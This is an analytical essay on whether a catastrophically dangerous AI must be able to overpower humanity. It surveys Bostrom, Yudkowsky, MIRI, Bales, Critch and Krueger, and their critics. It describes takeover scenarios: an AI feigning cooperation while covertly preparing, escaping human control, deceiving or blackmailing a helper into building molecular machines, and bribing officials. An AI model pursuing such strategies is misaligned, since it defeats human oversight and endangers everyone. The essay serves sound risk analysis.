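# Must a Dangerous Superintelligence Be Able to Overpower Humanity?

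## What Yudkowsky and Bostrom claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". His 1997 definition, which the online forum LessWrong quotes in its entry on the term, mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A chess program that outplays every human is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain. A system that met Bostrom's standard would also outdo people at negotiating, raising money, planning a campaign and designing machinery.

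An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers or people in general want, even if it has no malice. Misalignment can be mild, as in a chatbot that flatters its users, or extreme, as it would be in a machine that wiped out humanity to make room for factories.

Bostrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made much the same case more bluntly some years before Bostrom's book. Both assume that people would resist such a machine if they saw what it was doing, and think the resistance would probably fail. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used this prediction as a chapter title, *We'd Lose*, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone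 Dies*. In the longer argument, the prediction of defeat comes after claims about the machine's motives.

### Why a superintelligence might be an opponent

The argument starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system of almost any level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of the argument's premises he denied, and listed this thesis first. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

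The independence of intelligence and goals shows only that bad goals are possible. To argue that they are likely, Yudkowsky's circle points to how developers make current systems. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction written mostly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares training with natural selection. Selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced creatures that like sugar and fat, tastes that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training likewise shapes a network through its outward behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to check which goals the network has acquired. People dispute this premise at least as hotly as the separate premise about defeating humanity.

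The next claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals: to keep running, stop anyone from changing their final goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open in 2014. The machine could have reason to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. MIRI makes the point with the chess engine Stockfish, which captures pieces because this helps it win, without any hostility towards them. In the same way, people who might switch a machine off, or who need the same land, air and energy, would be obstacles to its goal.

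### Bostrom's route from intelligence to world domination

Bostrom introduces the idea with an analogy to gorillas, which are much stronger than people but now depend mostly on people for their survival. If a machine surpassed humans in general intelligence, human survival might come to depend mostly on the machine.

An analogy leaves open which abilities would do the work. Bostrom names six, which he calls cognitive superpowers. The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, lists them in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) with the use that an AI bent on taking control would have for each:

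- intelligence amplification, for raising its own intelligence further;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

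An AI has the hacking superpower only if its hacking substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so merely beating the best human hacker would not count. An AI with all six superpowers would therefore be stronger than everyone else together, more or less by definition, and Bostrom mainly has to show that a system could get that far. He relies on the idea that one skill can produce others, since a system good enough at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked.

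The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubted the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom emphasizes that humans have enormous power after a comparatively small increase in brain size over other apes. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

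Bostrom's central term is "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to Bostrom, whether a single AI project would gain one depends on how far ahead of its rivals it was when its system became superintelligent. That lead depends largely on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

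To gauge how large leads tend to be, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. With similar gaps between AI projects, two projects would almost never go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted only days. They might or might not if it were of medium length, and Bostrom thinks it highly likely that several would if it were slow.

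Bostrom argues that even if two projects' takeoffs overlapped, this would not guarantee a balance of power. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. During the three months between, the leader has a strong superintelligence while the follower's system is not yet improving itself much, and the leader could use that time to disable every competing project. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the summit and starts to roll down.

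Bostrom also argues that an AI system could pursue a hidden plan for a long time. Human conspiracies leak because their members have their own interests. The modules of an AI system need not have separate preferences, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

An agent with a decisive advantage may not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Some prominent people urged it to exploit the monopoly, including Bertrand Russell, who advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but it did not. If it had, the result might have been a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agency able to solve all major problems of global coordination. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world government or one dominant AI. Bostrom argues that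 a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, partly because it may view risk differently. A government that saw equal chances of dominance and ruin would probably hold back, but a machine with no aversion to risk might accept the gamble.

Grace summarizes the takeover scenario in four phases. Before criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the seed AI becomes the main driver of its own progress and acquires any superpowers it lacked. In the covert preparation phase, it works out a robust long-term plan, behaves cooperatively, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Most of the contest happens before anyone knows about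 it, and by the last phase humans have very little influence over the outcome.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for Grace's reading group, thought a small project was unlikely to take over. He argued that new technologies usually spread because selling or sharing them is more profitable than hoarding them, and that a small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He roughly estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. Even then, its effective budget would be ten trillion dollars, a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

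Another member of the group, writing as diegocaleiro, answered that nobody needs half of the world economy to dominate it. Controlling the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and an AI could also steal wealth that others had produced. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at stealing than the rest of the world is at preventing it, and that a firm that grew dominant honestly would be more likely to have its assets seized. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability would give a decisive advantage. He therefore disagreed with Bostrom mostly about how likely such a jump is, and much less about what would follow from one.

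### Yudkowsky's case, from 2008 to "We'd Lose"

Bostrom worries mainly about one project's lead over the others. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, worries about the gap between the machine and all of humanity. He thinks people misjudge this gap because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein compared with an ordinary person. On a scale from amoeba to human, he writes, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein fits inside a small dot. He instead compares humans with other species, pointing out that no mouse has ever been a general, an engineer or a skilled networker. In the draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that social skills "reside in the brain, not the liver", in answer to the objection that charm and leadership matter more than cleverness.

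Yudkowsky answers the objection that intelligence is no match for guns or money by pointing out that both are products of intelligence. Early humans had poor natural weapons and armour, and an observer who compared their claws and teeth with a lion's would not have predicted tanks. Humans won by inventing new ways to compete, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat humans in the same way.

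Yudkowsky supports this with arithmetic about speed. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, around half a millionth of the speed of light. Physics would allow a brain that ran a million times faster. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours. It could still act only as fast as human hands could act for it, so Yudkowsky says its first project would be to get faster hands.

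Yudkowsky sketches one way an AI could build molecular machines. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into parts with chosen functions, and e-mails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials the laboratories send by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and the AI uses that machine to build better ones. Yudkowsky imagines the whole sequence taking about a week. He warns against relying on the details, since each added detail makes a story less probable, and says that something smarter than himself would presumably find a better route.

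Yudkowsky forecasts the result but not the steps, a feature of the argument that critics find slippery and defenders think essential. He writes that a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city may take turns he can't guess, but he still knows where the car will end up. He also can't predict a stronger chess player's moves, because then he would play as well himself, but he can predict who will win. The chapter on physical details in his scenario is therefore an illustration, and refuting it would not refute the forecast. Whether that is a strength depends on whether the world resembles chess in the relevant way.

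In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also explains why he expects the gap to be wide. In Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each fission set off 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. A self-improving AI might pass a similar threshold, with each improvement triggering slightly more than one further improvement, even if its developers had been adding to it slowly and steadily until then.

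By 2025 MIRI was describing the winning side more simply, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI presents this as the least that a superintelligence could do. The scientists would do almost two hundred years of research every week, and they would win because they had better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century.

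MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, just as a car a hundred times faster does not make a trip to the shops a hundred times shorter. But it argues that fast thinkers would adapt. Engineers who design space probes run few physical tests, because each is expensive, and rely on planning and simulation instead. A mind for which every test is slow would always work that way, and would favour very small machinery or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly. MIRI also expects the system to avoid an open contest by making itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. It could prepare many plans at once, and only one would have to succeed.

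In *We'd Lose*, Yudkowsky and Soares address sceptics' questions about how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, whether the scenario depends on physically impossible technology, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to build. They keep the 2008 thesis that nobody can say how a superintelligence would win, but that it is safe to predict it would. Confidence has grown since 2008, when Yudkowsky declined to give narrow confidence intervals for how fast an AI would improve. MIRI's research leadership now puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in.

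### The argument in numbered premises

Yudkowsky and Bostrom differ in emphasis, but their reasoning fits a common form:

1. Developers can build an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and will do so unless someone stops them.
2. With anything like present methods, that AI would have goals its makers did not intend.
3. Nearly any such goals would give it reason to gather resources, keep running and prevent interference.
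4. People need the same resources and are able to interfere, so its pursuit of those goals would bring it into conflict with them.
5. **In that conflict, the humans would lose.**
6. A world arranged to suit the AI's goals would have no lasting place for people.

Therefore, if someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

Premise 5, the premise of defeat, is about what the AI would be able to do, whereas premises 2 to 4 are about what it would be motivated to do. MIRI makes the same distinction, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to act in ways that disempower and kill people, and that it would be able to destroy them.

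Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold premise 5 in different forms. Bostrom thinks it holds if one project comes out of the takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage, which he treats as a serious possibility whose likelihood depends on the speed of the takeoff. Yudkowsky treats it as close to a consequence of premise 1, because he thinks of intelligence as the source of every other kind of power. Whether that makes premise 5 true by definition is a separate question.

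### Is the power to win necessary for danger, or only sufficient?

The numbered argument is that catastrophe follows if an AI has goals that conflict with human survival and could overpower humanity. Readers often take Yudkowsky and Bostrom to hold that an AI is dangerous only if it could defeat humanity, so that anyone who shows that humans would win has shown that AI poses no catastrophic risk. The argument does not support that inference, because it leaves open whether catastrophe could happen even if the AI could not overpower humanity.

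Yudkowsky and Bostrom also don't think O is sufficient on its own. Treating it as sufficient is what Yudkowsky calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. His first example of the fallacy is the inference that people should not build AI because a powerful one could overwhelm all human resistance. He says this reasoning fails without a premise about motive.

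One passage in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter does sound as if a dangerous AI must be able to overpower humanity. He writes that if people picture a hostile AI as something like a human genius, the global catastrophic risk is "relatively mild", since the AI is not much more of a threat than a hostile genius would be. This comes close to saying that an AI that could not beat humanity would be no great worry. But he is discussing a single AI there, and in the next few lines he turns to many. If a "tribe" of AIs won a war against the human tribe and wiped it out, that would be an existential catastrophe. It would also be one if AIs came to dominate the world economically and gained effective control over the future of intelligent life, while pursuing goals that humans would find worthless. He mentions no war in this second case. One could stretch the word "overpower" to cover it, but it does not seem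 to require the AIs to defeat humanity in a fight.

He dwells on overwhelming power partly because he thinks large jumps in intelligence are probable. He also calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", because it exposes broken designs. If an AI would hurt people given unlimited power, something is wrong with the AI, whatever power it turns out to have. Similarly, a civil engineer can test a bridge design against an enormous load while knowing that smaller loads can also bring bridges down.

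MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could kill without hostility. One too powerful to regard people as a threat might still wipe them out as a side effect, because runaway construction could fill the Earth with waste heat within a few months. That machine would have no motive to fight, but people would certainly try to stop it from overheating the planet, so it must still be able to overpower them. The scenario therefore weakens the necessary reading less than it seems to. MIRI's policy proposal is stronger evidence against that reading. It wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI, and adds that the switch would also help with "limited AI mishaps", such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a health emergency. So MIRI accepts that AI can do harm without being able to overpower humanity, though it ranks such harm far below extinction.

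Bostrom's chapter "Multipolar Scenarios", the eleventh of fifteen in his book, is further evidence that he does not think danger requires a decisive strategic advantage. It considers a world in which several projects finish so close together that none gains such an advantage and no single AI can dominate. Bostrom still finds plenty to fear there. Cheap machine labour might push wages below what a human worker needs to live on, and competition might eventually leave a rich, busy economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Grace similarly notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and yet have no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies and the copies do not act as a unit.

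Someone who holds that a dangerous superintelligence must be able to overpower humanity could answer that the AIs in these cases have that power collectively, even though no single one has it. That may be true of the war between tribes, but it is harder to argue for an economy in which people sell their land, automate their own jobs and never face an opponent.

In their own writing, Yudkowsky and Bostrom claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and that this power combined with the wrong goals would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Neither claims that a catastrophe requires this power. But Yudkowsky thinks that if doom comes, it will almost certainly be because a machine overpowers humanity, which is probably why so many readers come away believing that such power is required.

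The distinction raises the questions of whether superhuman intelligence would bring the capacity to defeat human opposition, as premise 5 claims, and whether an AI needs that capacity to do catastrophic harm. A sceptic who hopes to dismiss the danger by showing that humans would win has to hold both that superhuman intelligence would not bring this capacity and that an AI could not cause a catastrophe without it. The researcher Kaj Sotala has proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", for an AI that could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. If systems can reach that level, the sceptic is wrong on the second point. The answers to both questions depend on what counts as overpowering people.

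## What counts as overpowering people

Writers on AI risk often use the word "overpower" without defining it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI takeover risk as the risk that advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and "able to overpower" it. Overpowering humanity could mean using an army of robots, carrying out a very good fraud or changing the planet irreversibly, so two people who disagree about whether an AI could do it may have different things in mind.

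Four invented cases help to separate the meanings:

- The drone commander is an AI that controls a fleet of armed drones and uses it to hold a large city against soldiers who are trying to switch it off.
- The briber is an AI that pays officials, forges evidence against anyone who suspects it, and ends up directing the government of a large country without hurting anybody.
- The adviser is an AI that only gives advice. Ministers, generals and company boards all follow it, because each of them is afraid of being the one who ignored it and turned out to be wrong.
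- The worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It shuts down hospitals, ports and power stations for six weeks and causes many deaths before engineers remove the last copy.

### Physical force and strategic defeat

In the narrowest sense, an AI overpowers people if it overcomes their resistance by physical force, which means killing, injuring or confining them, or credibly threatening to. The drone commander does this, but the briber and the adviser do not. The worm does not either, because the people it kills die when machines that patients depend on stop working, not through violence used to overcome anyone's resistance.

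An AI strategically defeats people if it gets its way, by any means, despite their efforts to prevent it. This includes every victory by force, but also victories by lawsuit, blackmail or a better offer. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the power to defeat everybody at once in this way, and the writer Holden Karnofsky means something similar by "defeat" in *AI could defeat all of us combined*.

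Force is only one of several ways an AI might get that far. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two routes to power besides the superpowers on Bostrom's list. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems might gain power by cooperating in very large numbers. People might also hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army lets an AI control its drones.

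The briber is a problem for the definition. If its deception worked perfectly, nobody would try to stop it, so strictly speaking it would have defeated no one. It would be odd if an AI could avoid the description by lying better. The obvious fix is to count people who would have tried to stop the AI if they had known what it was doing, so that the briber does defeat its opponents. But the definition can't also count people who would have resisted if they had known how things would turn out, because then almost any regrettable decision would be a defeat.

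Neither the adviser nor the worm overpowers anyone. The ministers know what they are doing and choose to do it, and the engineers try to remove the worm and succeed.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer a definition that does not require anyone to resist. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

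1. The transformation is at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

An AI also does not need to want anything to overpower people. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. An economy of automated companies that could sustain itself and grow without people might therefore be prepotent, even if no single machine ran it and nobody had fought it.

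Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence. In their view, Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume that the system is roughly a rational agent, and an AI could be dangerous with far fewer abilities than his definition requires. One ability might be enough, such as doing science and engineering better than the world's leading experts combined, manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources, or copying itself and using up physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. They compare the last of these to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not cleverer than the animal in any ordinary sense, and only has to get past its immune system.

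Prepotent AI is not harmful by definition. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned" only for prepotent AI that would leave humanity unable to survive. They expect most prepotent AI to be misaligned unless people take great care, because most large changes to the planet would take away something humans need. Humans depend on a narrow range of temperatures, a particular atmosphere, clean water and complicated food. Whether a system is prepotent also depends on how strong humanity is. If a war weakened humanity enough, a system that people could once control could become unstoppable without changing.

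The drone commander is not prepotent as long as other armies could retake the city. The worm is not prepotent either, though a faster one that wrecked the planet might be. The briber is not prepotent because its power consists of officials who do what it pays them to do. If everyone agreed to stop it, those officials would too, and it would lose its power. It could become prepotent only after using its position to acquire something that works without people, such as automated factories and weapons. The adviser fails the test for the same reason, since everyone could agree to stop listening to it.

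People never all agree, so they may never stop an AI that they could stop if they did. Critch and Krueger call an AI "extinctive" if it would lead humanity to extinction even though humanity could have prevented this at every point, and they mostly leave such AI aside. The adviser might be extinctive in this sense.

### What Bales says people would lose

Prepotence is defined by what a technology does to the Earth, whereas the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether humans would lose power. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power and get a great deal of it, and that their goals will include no concern for human flourishing.

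Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". To have power over someone is to be able to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other thereby has less power. But one party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

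Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things. The quick argument is that AIs will gain power and one side's gain is the other's loss, so people will lose power. This is invalid because it uses "power" to mean both the power to do things and power over people. To repair it, someone has to show either that AIs would come to control people or that their growing power to do things would harm people in some other way.

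Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination is being subject to illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the players but uses it with their consent and for their benefit, and so does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Even a cruel human dictator would leave humanity with some influence in this sense, since a human would still be deciding.

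Humanity could have no say in most of what happens without anyone being incapacitated. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

### When an AI's gain is humanity's loss

Bales identifies two ways powerful AI systems could disempower people. In one, an AI seeks control over people, either to use their labour or to keep them from switching it off or building a rival. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by them. A much stronger system would have little reason to control them. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through the zone at some point, but Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because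 any system able to control humanity might already have nothing to gain from doing so.

The case for this route is also simplest if force works better than trade. Wars use up resources even for the winner, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful AIs, some might side with the people. An AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such an employer would dominate its workers. On one view, it would not if the workers benefited, whatever its reasons for hiring them. Bales thinks it could still dominate them, and that the benefits would have to be weighed against that harm. He adds that trade itself can give one side power over the other, but the argument then needs an explanation of how.

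On the other route, the AI takes land, energy or materials that people need, or changes the world in ways that make their lives harder, without trying to control anyone. This does not require a Goldilocks zone, because the AI may have a use for the resources even if people offer it nothing and cannot threaten it. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. But the AI has to acquire its resources in a way that deprives others, and not every way does. A new mining technique, for example, could leave everyone with more metal.

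The worst outcomes on both routes depend heavily on how far the AI's goals extend. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, has a reason to want control of everything, while one that aims only to give advice on one trade within the next minute has almost none. He considers it an open empirical question which kind of goal future systems will have. Large numbers of modest systems might still together deprive people of what they need, a possibility Bales leaves for separate study.

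Bales ends by listing ten claims that the case for disempowerment relies on. Besides those above, they include that some systems will have goals, that people will fail to keep those goals compatible with human flourishing, and that people will voluntarily give the systems substantial power. The claims need not all be true, and disempowerment would not be certain even if they were. He concludes that the case is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

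In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung reasons that if an AI can disempower humanity and tries to, humanity will be disempowered. This looks shorter than Bales's argument. The step seems safe, but mainly because Dung's premise already grants the AI the ability to disempower people. Bales starts from a weaker assumption, that the AI can get things done, and his conditions connect this to the ability to disempower people.

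Bales's three forms have no minimum duration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of ever restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that standard. At the other extreme, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies "disempowerment" to individual conversations with AI assistants, for instance when an assistant substitutes its own value judgements for the user's. People can be disempowered in that sense without humanity losing any influence over the future.

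### The test cases again

The drone commander dominates the people of its city and probably incapacitates many of them, while the briber dominates a country. Neither disenfranchises humanity unless its reach grows greatly.

The adviser may have taken something from the ministers even though they could ignore it. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that being free to ignore each piece of advice does not make a person safe over the whole relationship. In his model, a person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what they had decided on their own. Messages that encourage reliance raise ε, which can fall again when those messages stop.

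Oberman measures the person's power by what they can still guarantee:

W = max over π of (min over σ of V)

Here π is the person's own plan of action, σ is the adviser's way of choosing messages, and V is how well things turn out by the person's standards. W is the best result the person can secure even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, W never rises as ε increases. When ε reaches 1, the adviser is in effect acting through the person. The person loses this power even if the adviser never gives bad advice. Bales similarly allows that an AI could dominate people merely by being able to control them, although he concentrates on cases where it does control them.

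Oberman has habit in mind and the ministers act from fear, but the same measure applies whatever the cause. If the ministers never dare to reject the advice, they can guarantee almost nothing. If the advice covers the main decisions of government and business, humanity has lost much of its influence over its own future, though perhaps not permanently, since people who still had the skills and institutions to decide for themselves could go back to doing so.

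The worm causes a severe but short loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. Their "bounded loss of control" category covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, which fits the worm well. Their "strict" category covers events as severe and permanent as human extinction. They also found that official definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report describes a loss of control with no clear path to regaining it, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

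*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of its examples is a court swamped with fake evidence generated by AI. The worm similarly stops hospitals from treating patients without controlling anyone. It incapacitates people in Bales's sense for six weeks, and then the survivors recover what they had lost.

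| Case | Physical force | Strategic defeat | Prepotence | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone commander | Yes | Yes | Only if no army could beat it and it transformed the Earth | Yes, within the city |
| Briber | No | Yes | Only if it transformed the Earth and no longer depended on people | Yes, within the country |
| Adviser | No | No | No, because people could agree to stop listening | Yes, perhaps not permanently |
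| Worm | No | No | No | Only for six weeks |

### Which criticisms apply to which meaning

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments do not rely on physical force, so they are not answered by the familiar objections that an AI has no body, that robots are clumsy, and that a program in a data centre cannot hold a gun. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI needs only one human helper, and most of Bostrom's six superpowers have nothing to do with weapons. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that a superintelligence might need no robots, perhaps only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. To answer these arguments, the objections would have to show that an AI without a body could not get people to act for it, or that their help would not be enough.

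Other critics doubt that the AI would win, whatever means it used, and this does challenge premise 5, the premise of defeat. A review of the book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would "actually succeed in overthrowing humanity" among three questions that the book leaves open. Christiano's point about theft also challenges this premise, as does Bales's suggestion that people might find allies among rival AIs. An argument that people could always shut a system down if they agreed to would also count against prepotence. The off switch that MIRI wants governments to build is in effect a plan to preserve that ability.

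Most of Bales's conditions concern whether an AI would disempower people, rather than whether it could. An AI with modest goals, or one that gained more from trade than from war, might leave people with everything they need. That would weaken the case for expecting disempowerment, but premise 5 could still be true, because an AI that prefers to trade may also be able to win a war.

Even if humans would win a fight, the adviser could still be dangerous, because nobody is fighting it. Someone who thinks the adviser is harmless has to argue that people would keep checking its advice, or that they could recover the habit of deciding for themselves. The worm is also dangerous even though the engineers defeat it, because it kills many people first.

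## Whether intelligence is power by definition

The shortest argument for premise 5 relies on a definition of intelligence and needs no takeover scenario. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then a machine more intelligent than all of humanity is better at achieving its goals than humanity is, and it gets its way whenever the two conflict. Anyone who accepts the definition has to accept the conclusion. But a definition cannot show that anything fits it, and much of the disagreement about premise 5 is about which definition people have in mind.

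### The slightly unbeatable opponent

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes almost this argument. It traces the word "intelligence" to Latin words meaning "choose between", and takes intelligence to be whatever lets an agent choose what happens and get it despite obstacles or active opposition. The post concludes that building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control over events, and says the argument needs no further steps.

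The post departs from Yudkowsky in places. It rejects the analogy between training and evolution, calls recursive self-improvement an everyday matter, and holds that today's large language models are not intelligent in the relevant sense, so making better ones is probably fine. It defends its definition by arguing that organisms die unless they keep working to stay alive, so every organism is constantly choosing one outcome against resistance. By that standard a bacterium is intelligent, which suggests that the definition differs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of the word.

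The more interesting part of the post concerns how small an advantage would be enough. An AI would need only to make decisions slightly more consistently well than any combination of humans opposing it. The post illustrates this with Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In its simplified version, ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, an average player has 2,000 to 2,500, and every additional 1,500 points multiplies a player's odds of winning an otherwise even match by three. If d is the difference in rating, then

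odds of winning = 3^(d / 1,500)

A player at the top of the scale is eight steps of 1,500 points above one rated 2,000. Each step triples the odds in the stronger player's favor, so the odds are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1. The post argues that the true odds are longer, because strong players no longer make the mistakes that a weak opponent could exploit. It adds that a drunk chess grandmaster can beat ten ordinary people at once without seeing the boards.

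These figures describe an enormous gap in skill, but the post's claim is about a slight one. By the same formula, a side with a 300-point lead wins only about 55 per cent of matches. A slight edge becomes decisive through repetition. The stronger side would win a majority of 101 independent matches about 87 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. Repetition helps an AI only if it can survive its defeats, since a system that was switched off after losing an early round could not play the rest.

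The formula also assumes that the match is even apart from the difference in skill. Both teams in Dota 2 start with equivalent positions and follow the same rules. In a conflict with a new AI, humanity would start with the armies, the money and the electricity supply. The odds don't measure how much skill the AI would need to overcome that advantage.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

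The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes being asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that his definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are very competent, but people who imagine a superintelligence are not imagining a more extreme version of Trump.

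One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas. Patel points out that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill, and that physicists do not run the world. He suspects that such skill may be even less closely correlated with extreme power than height is, but he offers no data.

In Patel's account, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because he has authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading about this because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and left out most other things. Patel also cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and it acquired an empire. Patel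 therefore thinks that intelligence matters more to the power of groups than to that of individuals, a view he takes partly from the economist Garett Jones. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI to outthink them.

The Stalin example refutes a definition of intelligence that counts everything an agent can get done with the resources it commands. Most of Stalin's power lay in the Soviet state, and a less able man in his place would still have had a great deal of it. A defender of the definition could hold resources fixed and measure intelligence by how well an agent would do from a given starting position, averaged over many kinds of task, in which case Stalin would no longer rank first.

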